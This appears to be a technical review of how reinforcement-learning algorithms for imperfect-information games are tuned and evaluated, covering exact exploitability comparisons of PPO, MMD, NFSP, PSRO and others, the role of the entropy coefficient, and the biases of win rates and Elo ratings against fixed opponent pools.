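In 2023 Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method that did about as well as CFR on games small enough to store in a table. Sokota is also one of Rudolph's co-authors. MMD chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

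Here $q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term favours moves with high estimated value, the second pulls the policy toward a reference policy $\rho$, and the third keeps each step small. If $\rho$ gives all $n$ moves equal probability, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \log n - H(\pi)$, where $H$ is entropy, so the second term amounts to an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$.

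Like MMD, PPO maximises value, has an entropy bonus and limits the size of its steps. If MMD works in these games, PPO should too, unless the details of how each limits its steps matter a lot. Rudolph and colleagues proposed that the difference in results came from tuning, and gave three reasons specific to this field. First, researchers expected PPO to fail, so they had little reason to keep searching for better settings when it did. Second, many of them tuned on head-to-head results, which can be intransitive and therefore confusing. Third, MMD had worked with much more entropy than is usual in single-player problems, so a search around the usual values could have missed the good settings.

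They hypothesized that well-tuned policy-gradient methods of this general type match or beat the deep-learning algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. They tested seven algorithms.

| Algorithm | Basis | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play | One network learns best responses and another imitates their average |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Each round adds a trained best response to a pool of policies |
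| ESCHER | CFR | Networks estimate the regrets |
| R-NaD | Regularised self-play | The policy learns while tied to an earlier snapshot of itself |
| MMD | Policy gradient | PPO with an extra penalty on moving away from the previous policy |
| PPO | Policy gradient | Clipped updates plus an entropy bonus |
| PPG | Policy gradient | PPO-style updates alternate with an auxiliary training phase |

### Exact exploitability in five large games

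Exact exploitability had mostly been available only for tiny games. The usual one is Leduc poker, which has 936 information states (an information state is everything a player knows at one point in a game). With so few, an algorithm visits each one many times and has to learn a precise answer for it. In a large game it must play sensibly in situations it has never met, so success on Leduc may not carry over.

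Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast exploitability code for five larger games. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns raising a claim about all the dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four are classical and abrupt versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a three-by-three board with the opponent's pieces hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell moves again in the classical version but loses the turn in the abrupt version.

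| Game | Information states | First player's average payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

The code represents each policy in sequence form. For each sequence of a player's own moves, it stores the product of the probabilities that the policy gives those moves. If the two players' lists of products are $x$ and $y$, the first player's average payoff is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the game's payoffs and chance probabilities. With one player's list fixed, finding the other's best response is a linear problem, which the program solves exactly by working backwards from the end of the game. The two best responses give the exploitability. The sequence form is about 1,000 times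 smaller than the full game tree, and the program generates $A$ piece by piece instead of storing it. On a 24-core machine, a best response took 11 seconds in Liar's Dice and 27 to 47 seconds in the board games. The standard OpenSpiel code ran out of memory on all five games.

The exp-a-spiel package is public, so anyone who trains a policy on these games can measure its exploitability exactly. It also includes table-based solvers, one of which, discounted CFR, reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe after 512 iterations. The deep methods are still far from that. A trained MMD policy in the same game had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14, so the test compares policies that all have sizeable weaknesses.

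### Fifty configurations and five finalists

Rudolph and colleagues trained 50 configurations for every pairing of algorithm and game, with three seeds each and 10 million steps per run, for a total of 5,250 runs. For each pairing, they then trained the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability on ten fresh seeds each, which took another 1,750 runs. The fresh seeds avoid selection bias, and keeping five configurations makes the result less dependent on a single one chosen from three seeds.

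To draw a configuration, they multiplied each hyperparameter's default by $2^N$, where $N$ was a random integer from −3 to 3. PPO's learning rate, 0.00025 by default, could therefore range from about 0.00003 to 0.002. For some quantities that cannot exceed 1, they instead raised the default to the power $2^N$, so a default of 0.1 could range from 0.00000001 to about 0.75.

PPO had eight tuned hyperparameters with seven possible values each, which makes $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, combinations. Fifty draws cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them. The draws will probably include one from the top 5%, but that is the top 5% of the combinations that these defaults and this factor of 64 allow. The defaults therefore matter a lot, and they came mostly from public code. The main exception was the entropy coefficient of the three policy-gradient methods, for which Rudolph and colleagues used a default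 of 0.05, inspired by the 2023 MMD paper.

They also checked the code they had written or adapted. Their version of NFSP reproduced OpenSpiel's results on Leduc poker, and their version of MMD reproduced the approximate exploitability that its inventors published for two of the five games.

### What the runs showed

Overall, MMD, PPO and PPG performed about equally well and better than the other methods. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though in Dark Hex several of its configurations found an equilibrium on some seeds but not others. ESCHER did poorly in every game.

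Head-to-head results were similar. The table shows PPO's average payoff per game against three of the other algorithms. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and each side moves first in half the games.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
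| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Liar's Dice has no draws, so a payoff of 0.49 means that PPO won about 75% of its games against PSRO. The three policy-gradient methods were within 0.03 of each other, but the order of the weaker algorithms changed with the game. ESCHER beat PSRO by 0.34 in Liar's Dice and lost to it by 0.03 in Dark Hex.

MMD was designed with these games in mind, so its success is little evidence that the field had underrated ordinary methods. PPO and PPG are ordinary methods and also did well, which is much stronger evidence.

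### The entropy coefficient

Rudolph and colleagues also fitted a model to predict exploitability from the hyperparameters and ranked each one's contribution. For PPO, the entropy coefficient ranked first in all five games. Entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability, averaged over the games and the three policy-gradient methods. The widely used code libraries Stable Baselines and RLlib set PPO's coefficient to 0 by default. OpenSpiel and PufferLib use 0.01, CleanRL uses 0.01 or 0.001, and RL-Games and Tianshou use 0 or 0.01.

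An idealised calculation shows the effect of the coefficient $\alpha$. With only the first two terms of the MMD formula and a uniform $\rho$, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. If one move is worth 0.1 more than another, the policy prefers it by about 22,000 to 1 with $\alpha = 0.01$, 7 to 1 with $\alpha = 0.05$, and 1.6 to 1 with $\alpha = 0.2$. PPO rescales its value estimates during training, so these ratios do not carry over exactly, but a smaller coefficient still produces a stronger preference. If the coefficient is small, a slight and perhaps temporary advantage can push the policy almost entirely onto one move, which starts the cycling. If it is very large, the policy stays close to random even where one move is clearly better.

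The evidence for the range is fairly good because the search drew every hyperparameter independently, so configurations with high entropy had no systematic advantage in their other settings. But each of the seven entropy values got only about seven of an algorithm's 50 configurations, so the boundaries of 0.05 and 0.2 are approximate.

A researcher who took PPO from a library and left this setting at its default would have had a weak baseline without doing anything unusual. Newer work has started to account for this. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, includes PPO with and without an entropy schedule among its baselines, and the two performed about equally there.

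### Did the search favour PPO?

Rudolph and colleagues did the tuning themselves and expected the rival algorithms to lose, so they ask readers to scrutinise the tuning. The most obvious concern is the entropy value. They had already found that larger entropy bonuses led to much better policies, and the value of 0.05 came from the MMD paper, which had tested on Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, two of the same five games. PPO's search therefore started from a good entropy value.

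Centring the search on 0.05 gave PPO more chances to combine a good entropy coefficient with good values of the other hyperparameters, but a search centred on OpenSpiel's default of 0.01 would probably have found decent configurations too. Centred on 0.05, the search could draw 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and three of these seven values lie in the good range. Centred on 0.01, only the largest value, 0.08, would lie there. About seven of the 50 draws would still have used it, and the chance of missing it entirely would have been about 0.05%. A search centred on 0.001 would have gone no higher than 0.008, which is below the good range. A search centred on 0 could have drawn only 0, because it works by doubling or halving the central value.

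The rivals' defaults are a more serious problem, at least for NFSP and PSRO. ESCHER started from values that its inventors had used on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex, so it also had a head start, but it still lost. NFSP started from an example script for Leduc poker, a game thousands of times smaller. Rudolph and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser for every algorithm, but kept a default learning rate of 0.01 for NFSP and for the networks inside PSRO. The search multiplied that default by powers of two from 1/8 to 8, which gives rates from 0.00125 to 0.08. Adam commonly runs at 0.001 or below, and PPO's own range went no higher than 0.002. The search may therefore have included no good learning rate for either NFSP or PSRO.

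Rudolph and colleagues also tested one other range for the number of games used to train each PSRO best response, replacing 125 to 8,000 with 2,500 to 160,000. Exploitability got worse in all four board games. At the 10th percentile of the 50 configurations, it rose from 0.72 to 0.97 in Dark Hex and from 0.75 to 0.93 in Abrupt Dark Hex, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They call the new range wider, but both ranges span a factor of 64, and the new one is 20 times higher. The worse results are less surprising given that, at 160,000 games of at least five moves each, 10 million steps allow at most about a dozen best responses, and double oracle needs many. The test shows that longer training per response does not help PSRO within this budget. It does not show whether a different learning rate or budget would.

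### What the experiment cannot settle

The study tested one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. For the first two, it used the original NFSP (2016) and PSRO (2017), although dozens of later variants exist, especially of PSRO. The learner used inside each algorithm could also matter. NFSP and PSRO trained their best responses with DQN here, whereas *NashPG* (2025) describes a comparison on two of the same games in which both use PPO. If PPO is a much better learner in these games, some of the gap may be due to DQN rather than to fictitious play or double oracle.

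Categorical choices and some numerical ones went untuned. All seven algorithms used a network with three layers of 512 units, and PPO's GAE λ, which controls how it averages reward estimates over future moves, stayed at 0.95. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports policy-gradient baselines that beat the results from Rudolph and colleagues on three of the five games. Those baselines trained on about 4.1 million games, which in tic-tac-toe means at least 20 million moves, so part of the improvement may come from longer training. Either way, the 2026 comparison did not show PPO at its best.

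Training for 10 million steps may favour algorithms that learn quickly. Preliminary experiments suggested that all seven algorithms were still improving at that point, and nobody knows whether they would rank the same after 100 million steps.

The choice of games is the hardest limitation to overcome. Four of the five are small board games with hidden pieces. In Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The second player's policy therefore doesn't affect exploitability, which is the chance that a best-responding second player beats the first. PSRO succeeded only in Dark Hex, possibly because the game does not require mixing.

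None of the five games contains many moves that are always bad, and a uniform entropy bonus rewards bad moves as much as good ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested games with many bad moves. In one, players choose rock, paper or scissors by walking to the right square on a grid, and forfeit if they don't arrive in time. Nearly all walks end in a forfeit. Two versions of PPO with a uniform entropy bonus finished with exploitabilities of 0.37 and 0.50. A version that pulled the policy toward a running average of its own past weights reached 0.28, and the averaged policy itself reached 0.18. Without the grid, the methods did not differ significantly. The finding that PPO needs a strong entropy bonus may therefore hold only for games where most moves are worth considering.

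Rudolph and colleagues write that the results "unambiguously support" their hypothesis, but that they do not claim to have established it. The evidence is strong that PPO is a serious baseline in games like these, and that beating PPO when its entropy coefficient is 0.01 or less shows very little. The evidence is much weaker that fictitious play, double oracle and CFR are poor foundations for deep learning. Testing that would require a comparison in which proponents of those methods do the tuning. Rudolph and colleagues published every run and released their code partly to make such a comparison possible.

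### Equal and unequal trials in 2026

Later papers on the same family of methods divide their tuning effort in quite different ways. Maidment and colleagues tested 700 configurations of each of three methods in every game, with three seeds per configuration, then reported the best configuration over 24 seeds. Across nine games, they used 56,700 tuning runs, about eight times as many runs as the whole study by Rudolph and colleagues, though on much smaller games. They varied the entropy coefficient for the two uniform-bonus methods from 0.0001 to 32, a range probably wide enough to include good values. They say that their results hold for this budget and that more search might improve any of the methods. Their own algorithm has a small advantage because each run yields two policies, the latest and the averaged one, and they count a win if either has the lowest exploitability.

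*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) used two of those methods with unequal search budgets. PPO with a running-average pull got 200 trials of a guided search, while PPO with a uniform bonus got a grid of 56. The grid covered every combination of 14 entropy values and two on-off choices, whether to lower the entropy and whether to lower the learning rate during training, so more trials would have needed more values or more hyperparameters.

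The difference still matters for comparing the two methods. If all 256 settings were equally good and their results differed only by luck, the method with 200 trials would produce the best result 78% of the time (200/256). But Lanier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether starting training games from the middle of recorded play helps. They compared different shares of such starts within each method, where the budgets were equal, so the imbalance hardly affects their main result.

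### The share of settings that work

Some papers report how often an algorithm works across a range of settings, instead of its best score. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares the method it is named after with R-NaD. GARIP pulls the policy toward a running average of its past, and R-NaD pulls it toward a snapshot that it replaces after every $K$ updates. Each method was tested on a grid of 25 settings, on small games given by a payoff table. 56% of GARIP's settings converged, compared with 20% of R-NaD's. At their best settings, the two performed equally well.

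The share of settings that work matters to a researcher with little compute. If the shares carried over to another game, three random trials would find a working setting 91% of the time for GARIP and 49% for R-NaD. With 50 trials, finding one would be practically certain for both. So sensitivity of this size cannot by itself explain why R-NaD fell behind in the study by Rudolph and colleagues, which tested 50 configurations of it.

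Savcı's second experiment shows that the share depends heavily on the grid. Savcı trained both methods on the Coin Game, a two-player gridworld game, and counted a run as collapsed if a newly trained exploiter could win against the final policy. Collapse seems to depend on how far the reference policy lags behind the current one. The lag of a running average is roughly constant, while the lag of a snapshot grows from zero to $K$ and then drops back. The following counts, each out of 40 runs, match the two methods by their largest lag.

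| Largest lag, in updates | GARIP runs that collapsed | R-NaD runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | not run |
| 50 | 0 | not run |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 19 |
| 800 | 30 | 22 |

At equal lag the methods perform almost the same until 800, where GARIP does worse. Over the full grids, 25% of GARIP's runs and 32% of R-NaD's collapsed, a difference well within the uncertainty. Leaving out GARIP's two slowest settings would cut its share of collapsed runs to 11 in 160, or 7%. An earlier draft reported that 7%, but Savcı withdrew the figure after finding that its range did not include the slow settings. The remaining argument for GARIP is that its usual default, a lag of 100, is safe, whereas a common choice for R-NaD, $K = 200$, is not. That is a fair point about defaults, but R-NaD users can get the same safety by halving $K$.

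R-NaD was also sensitive to its settings on Leduc poker, where its NashConv ranged from 0.24 to 2.01 depending on how strongly and for how long the policy was pulled toward the snapshot. In the runs by Rudolph and colleagues, the strength of that pull was R-NaD's most important hyperparameter in four of the five games.

Leal (2026) handled default settings differently in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, which tests whether the choice of reference policy decides which of several equilibria training reaches. An earlier version had produced strange results in some games, and Leal traced all of them to the step size inherited from previous work. For the new version, Leal fixed a rule in advance. A game kept the inherited settings if the baseline, with a uniform reference, reached a median NashConv below 0.001 and landed in nearly the same place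 on every seed. Otherwise, every experiment on that game used a smaller step and a longer run. Only Kuhn poker kept the inherited settings.

Because the rule depends only on the baseline, Leal could not use it to tune toward the hoped-for result. It also revealed a failure that exploitability alone would not have shown. With the old step size, training on one game came very close to equilibrium, but different seeds led to different equilibria. The single run in the earlier version had ended near the expected equilibrium by luck.

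## What a result against fixed opponents measures

The five games in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues were small enough for exact exploitability. In larger games, most papers report a win rate against fixed opponents: a scripted bot, an old checkpoint (a copy of a policy saved earlier in training) or a pool of several such players. Write $s(\pi, j)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ against opponent $j$, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If opponent $j$ accounts for a share $w_j$ of the evaluation games, the reported win rate estimates

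$$W(\pi) = \sum_j w_j\, s(\pi, j).$$

Playing more games makes the estimate of $W$ more precise, but it gives no information about results against opponents outside the pool or against the same opponents in different proportions.

### The same strategies in two pools

Suppose each bot in a rock-paper-scissors pool always repeats one move, and 50% of the bots play rock, 20% paper and 30% scissors. An agent that always plays paper beats the rock bots, draws with the paper bots and loses to the scissors bots. Counting a draw as half a win, it scores 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.60. In a second pool with the shares of rock and scissors swapped, the same agent scores 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.40.

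| Strategy under test | Pool 1: 50% rock, 20% paper, 30% scissors | Pool 2: 30% rock, 20% paper, 50% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always rock | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Always scissors | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Paper leads in the first pool and comes last in the second. If $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the shares of rock, paper and scissors bots, paper scores $R + P/2$ and rock scores $S + R/2$. Since the shares add up to 1, paper outscores rock exactly when $S$ is below one third. In a pool of 100 bots, going from 33 scissors bots to 34 therefore puts rock ahead of paper.

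The even mixture scores 0.50 in every pool. Some other strategy scores higher unless the pool is perfectly balanced, so a win rate never ranks the mixture first, even though it is the only policy in the table that no opponent can exploit.

An opponent pool can also consist of old checkpoints. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained badminton agents by self-play and tested them against 30 checkpoints, saved every 200,000 training steps, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some did well against recent opponents and badly against an older style. Agents that trained mostly against their newest versions stopped improving after about 3 million steps, while agents that switched at that point to a wider range of past versions kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Ding repeated the comparison with five seeds, which makes the difference fairly credible. But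 the wider training mix was also more similar to the test pool, so some of the gain may come from practice against similar opponents.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Many papers convert game results into ratings. The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent $i$ a number $r_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same formula and adjusts the ratings after every game, while a Bradley-Terry fit looks for the ratings that make all the results together most likely. At the best fit, each agent's expected total score equals its actual total score:

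$$\sum_{m} P(i \text{ beats } j_m) = \sum_{m} s_m,$$

where $j_m$ is the opponent in game $m$ and $s_m$ the result. Given the schedule, the only thing about an agent's own results that affects the fit is this total, which depends on the pool just as the win rate does.

Suppose every bot in the rock-paper-scissors pools has a fixed rating of 1,200. An agent with win rate $W$ then gets a rating of $1200 + 400\log_{10}(W/(1-W))$. In the first pool, paper rates 1,270 and rock 1,235. In the second, rock rates 1,308 and paper 1,130. Paper goes from leading rock by about 35 points to trailing it by 178, although neither strategy has changed.

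Ratings also assume that there are no cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 84% of the time. If C actually beats A, the fit still gives all three a rating, but at least one of the win rates predicted from those ratings is badly wrong.

The results in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) depend on the opponent pool. The paper tests KLENT, a self-play algorithm that trains without look-ahead search, on five board games. The main measure is the win rate against one anchor per game, a frozen network from the public library Pgx. The paper also converts this win rate into an Elo score by fixing the anchor at 1,000, so KLENT's 89% in Go on a 9×9 board becomes about 1,363. With a single anchor, the conversion only puts the win rate on another scale.

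The paper presents its Elo scores as supplementary because, in preliminary experiments, the ratings of unchanged agents moved significantly when other agents joined or left the evaluation. Fixing one agent's rating as an anchor does not prevent this, since redundant or one-sided additions to the pool can still shift the other agents' ratings. The paper concludes that Elo scores from two papers are comparable only if the tournaments were identical.

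### Fifty agents ranked in two ways

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, measured how much such choices can change a ranking. The paper trained agents with five recipes to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws an Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. A recipe determines which older agents, called teachers, a new agent first learns to copy, and which opponents it then practises against. Ten checkpoints from each recipe played a round robin with 500 games per pair. The 20 checkpoints with the highest ratings then played a second round robin with 2,000 games per pair.

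Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley-Terry rating and also by the number of opponents they beat in more than half of their games. An agent that wins 70% of its games against two opponents and 45% against two others wins 57.5% overall but beats only two opponents. An agent that wins 52% against three opponents and 48% against the fourth wins 51% overall and beats three. The table shows two real agents, the final checkpoint of recipe A and a checkpoint of recipe B-grpo.

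| Agent | Tournament | Games won | Place by rating | Place by opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 50 agents | 58.5% | 1 | 8 |
| Recipe A | best 20 | 53.9% | 2 | 9 |
| Recipe B-grpo | 50 agents | 57.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Recipe B-grpo | best 20 | 54.5% | 1 | 1 |

Among the 50 opponents, the recipe A agent won 76% of its games against its easiest and 37% against its hardest, while the B-grpo agent won between 49% and 70% against each. Removing the 30 lowest-rated opponents removed many of the recipe A agent's easy wins, and the two agents swapped places in the ratings. Chance may have contributed, since the B-grpo agent won only 237 more games than the recipe A agent, out of 38,000 each.

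The number of opponents an agent beats still depends on which opponents are in the pool. Nine of the 20 finalists were checkpoints from one B-grpo training run, so an agent that loses narrowly to one of them probably loses to several, and each loss counts separately.

In the larger tournament, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every pairing. Some of these cycles probably come from pairs too close to separate in 500 games, but chance does not explain all of them. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a margin whose 95% interval excluded an even result. Luck would produce only about five such pairs even if all the agents were equally strong. Rankings based on Nash equilibria or α-Rank treat cycles differently, but they also start from a table of results among chosen agents.

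Ananda Kumar also tested the 20 finalists against four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based bot and two large language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, in text form. The table gives averages over each recipe's finalists.

| Recipe | Teachers and practice | Wins against the language models | Wins against random | Wins against the rule-based bot | Average place among the 20 |
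|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | As A, but with at least 40% of practice against fixed opponents | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | Six checkpoints of the algorithm GRPO | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | No teachers; practice mostly against its own past versions | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | Six checkpoints of PPO | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | Five algorithms and the rule-based bot | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

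A-plus did best against all four outsiders but finished near the bottom among the trained agents, so the choice of opponents would have determined whether it was selected. Across the 20 finalists, an agent's rank among its peers had almost no relation to its rank against the language models (rank correlation −0.12).

A-plus's lead over the random player and the rule-based bot deserves less weight than its lead over the language models. The practice pool for A and A-plus included the rule-based bot and apparently the random player, so these games partly measure performance against training opponents. No recipe trained against the language models. But each recipe had a single seed, and the three A-plus finalists are checkpoints of one run. The experiment clearly shows that the ranking of these 20 agents depends on who they play, but it is weak evidence that practice against fixed opponents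 generally makes agents more robust.

### What fixed opponents are good for

Self-play results alone don't measure progress, because an agent wins about half its games against copies of itself however strong it becomes. A random opponent is too weak to separate good agents from mediocre ones. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) report that their agents for the card game Gin Rummy beat a random player more than 99% of the time.

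They therefore wrote a fixed expert, which computes the best arrangement of its own hand exactly and follows three simple rules for everything else. It won most of its games against every agent they trained. It plays 600 games in about two minutes, so they could use it to grade more than a hundred training runs. They could also use it to compare very different players. Their best small network won 34% of its games against the expert. A search program that guessed the hidden cards won 26% with 120 simulated games per move, and the same program won 85% when it could see them.

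A strong opponent can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. Kelidari and colleagues repeated their grading method on Leduc poker, where they could compute a nearly optimal opponent. A simple self-play learner came close to breaking even, losing 0.085 per game, compared with about 0.78 for a random player. This shows that the learner avoids the mistakes that an optimal opponent punishes without adapting, but it may still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock also breaks even against the optimal mixture.

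Fixed opponents also allow comparison between papers, provided that both papers use identical settings, including the tested agent's search budget. Ota and colleagues tested KLENT at 9×9 Go against two established programs, GnuGo and Pachi, at the strength settings used in earlier papers. KLENT won all 100 games against GnuGo and 81% of its games against Pachi. The Pgx baseline had earlier beaten the same version of Pachi 62 to 38. The two Pachi results are not directly comparable, because KLENT used 2,000 search simulations per move, while the baseline configuration that Ota and colleagues describe used 800.

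*MINDGAMES* (2026) provides a pool of fixed opponents for language-model agents. In the competition it reports, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games of negotiation, deduction and bluffing. In one of the games, Secret Mafia, some agents made so many invalid moves that the ranking partly rewarded surviving other players' errors. The organisers then published a frozen set of highly ranked agents with low error rates, along with a fixed schedule that balances the roles, so that anyone can rate a new agent offline. Excluding error-prone agents removes the worst distortion, but a rating against this set still measures performance against strong, rule-abiding agents from one competition.

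If an agent will enter a known competition or play against a particular program, its average payoff against those opponents is the right quantity to estimate, and a cautious equilibrium policy may be the wrong choice. The problem arises when a paper presents such an average as a measure of general strength.

### How a test opponent becomes training data

A researcher can overfit an agent to an opponent without training against it, by choosing hyperparameters, a checkpoint or a stopping time based on the win rate against that opponent.

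Kelidari and colleagues never trained against their expert, but they used results against it to choose which checkpoint to release, and they acknowledge that this biases the headline number upward. Part of that bias comes from luck in the games. Suppose a run saves ten equally good checkpoints and each plays 500 games against the expert. At a win rate near 32%, each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points, and the best of the ten would beat the last by about 3 points on average. The paper reports an average gap of 2.5 points between the best and last checkpoints over nine runs, and treats it as a sign that play worsens after a peak in training. Selection alone could produce that gap unless it was measured on new games.

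The final agent played 2,000 fresh games against the expert, which removes selection for luck but not selection for a style that does well against that opponent. It won 34.2% of them, up from about 30% for the previous champion. In direct play against that champion, it won only 51.4%, which is within the margin of error of an even match. The improvement against the expert may be real, but it is weak evidence of how the two agents compare.

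Automated agents can tune against a fixed pool far more persistently than a person would. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that human contestants had written for them. In each game, the human programs and their ratings stayed fixed while an AI model wrote, tested and revised its own program. The model could use 128 units on matches against opponents of its choice, with detailed replays, and request 16 evaluations against the entire pool. Its final score was the best rating from any full evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5, working through the coding tool Claude Code, reached first place in six of the 12 games.

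Here the full pool of opponents is used for both practice and testing. Yang and colleagues state that the results do not measure generalization to unseen opponents, and that first place does not imply a direct win over the human leader. The score also does not separate gains from better play from gains from learning to counter particular programs. Reaching the top of a real competition ladder by studying one's rivals is still an achievement, and human contestants study their rivals too.

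One experiment shows that it is hard to separate learning good strategy from learning to exploit particular opponents. On the strategy game Miracle, the model GLM-5.3 finished 26th when it studied replays of its own matches and 15th in a separate run when it studied matches between programs in the pool. It may have learned good strategy from those programs, their weaknesses, or both.

Setting some opponents aside would separate the two effects. The pools hold between 44 and 323 programs, enough for the AI model to practise on half and be scored once on the other half. The split would have to keep each contestant's programs together, because some contestants submitted several related versions. Those contestants also get extra weight in every average over the pool.

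A program that wins every game would have an infinite rating, so Yang and colleagues add one imaginary draw against an opponent with the pool's average rating. The program's rating then depends on how many games it played. If all opponents had the average rating, a program that won all $N$ games would be rated $400\log_{10}(2N+1)$ points above it, which is 529 points after 10 games and 921 after 100.

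Results also varied between repetitions. The paper has two sets of results for GLM-5.3 with apparently identical settings, and on Pacman the model ranked fourth in one and first in the other. A single climb up the ladder is therefore one sample from a distribution, like the result from a single training seed.

### Scripted adversaries in cooperative benchmarks

Benchmarks for teamwork often include a fixed opponent as part of the environment. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used test for algorithms that train teams, each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's own scripted AI. Researchers report the share of battles won and usually interpret it as a measure of cooperation.

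The team trains and is evaluated against the same script, which does not adapt, so the team's win rate depends on both coordination and knowledge of the script's behavior. If the scripted units tend to chase the nearest agent, one agent can lead part of the enemy army away while its teammates defeat the rest. An algorithm that finds this trick may score higher than one whose tactics would also work against an opponent that adapts.

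The paper introducing SMACv2, a later version of the benchmark, reports an even simpler shortcut. On many of the original maps, the battles were so similar that policies given little more than the time step could win a fair share of them. SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, but the opponent is still the scripted AI.

A win rate against the script is a valid measure of performance on that task, just as a score is on an Atari game, where the program also controls the enemies. Claiming that one algorithm produces better teamwork than another requires more evidence, such as results against a second script that behaves differently and that neither team faced in training, or matches between teams trained by the two algorithms.

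### Scoring average results and robustness together

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a benchmark that scores an agent on its average result against a pool of opponents and on its worst result against any one of them. Each game has 1,000 rounds, and the return is the number of rounds won minus the number lost. Because players remember earlier rounds, they can exploit patterns in an opponent's moves, at the risk of becoming predictable themselves.

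The pool contains 43 bots from two programming competitions held around 2000. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. The strongest, Greenberg, keeps many predictors of its opponent's next move and follows those that have worked best. If $G(\pi, j)$ is an agent's average return against bot $j$, the benchmark computes

$$\text{population return} = \frac{1}{43}\sum_{j} G(\pi, j), \qquad \text{within-population exploitability} = \max_j\, \big(-G(\pi, j)\big),$$

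and subtracts the second from the first to get an aggregate score.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot) | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine (bot) | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL (reinforcement learning against the bots) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Phasenbott (bot) | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
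| Random, each move a third of the time | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

Using both measures changes the ranking. Phasenbott earns more on average than the language model but has a lower aggregate score, because one bot in the pool beats it by 112 rounds per game. The random player is hard to exploit but earns nothing, a poor result in a pool with so many exploitable bots. Its exploitability should be zero. The measured value of 9.31 comes largely from taking the maximum over 43 noisy averages, the same maximization bias that affects a hyperparameter search.

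The aggregate weights both measures equally, but a user of the benchmark can change the weights. Iocaine leads PopRL by 3 points. If exploitability counted half as much, the two would tie at 252.5, and with any smaller weight on exploitability PopRL would lead.

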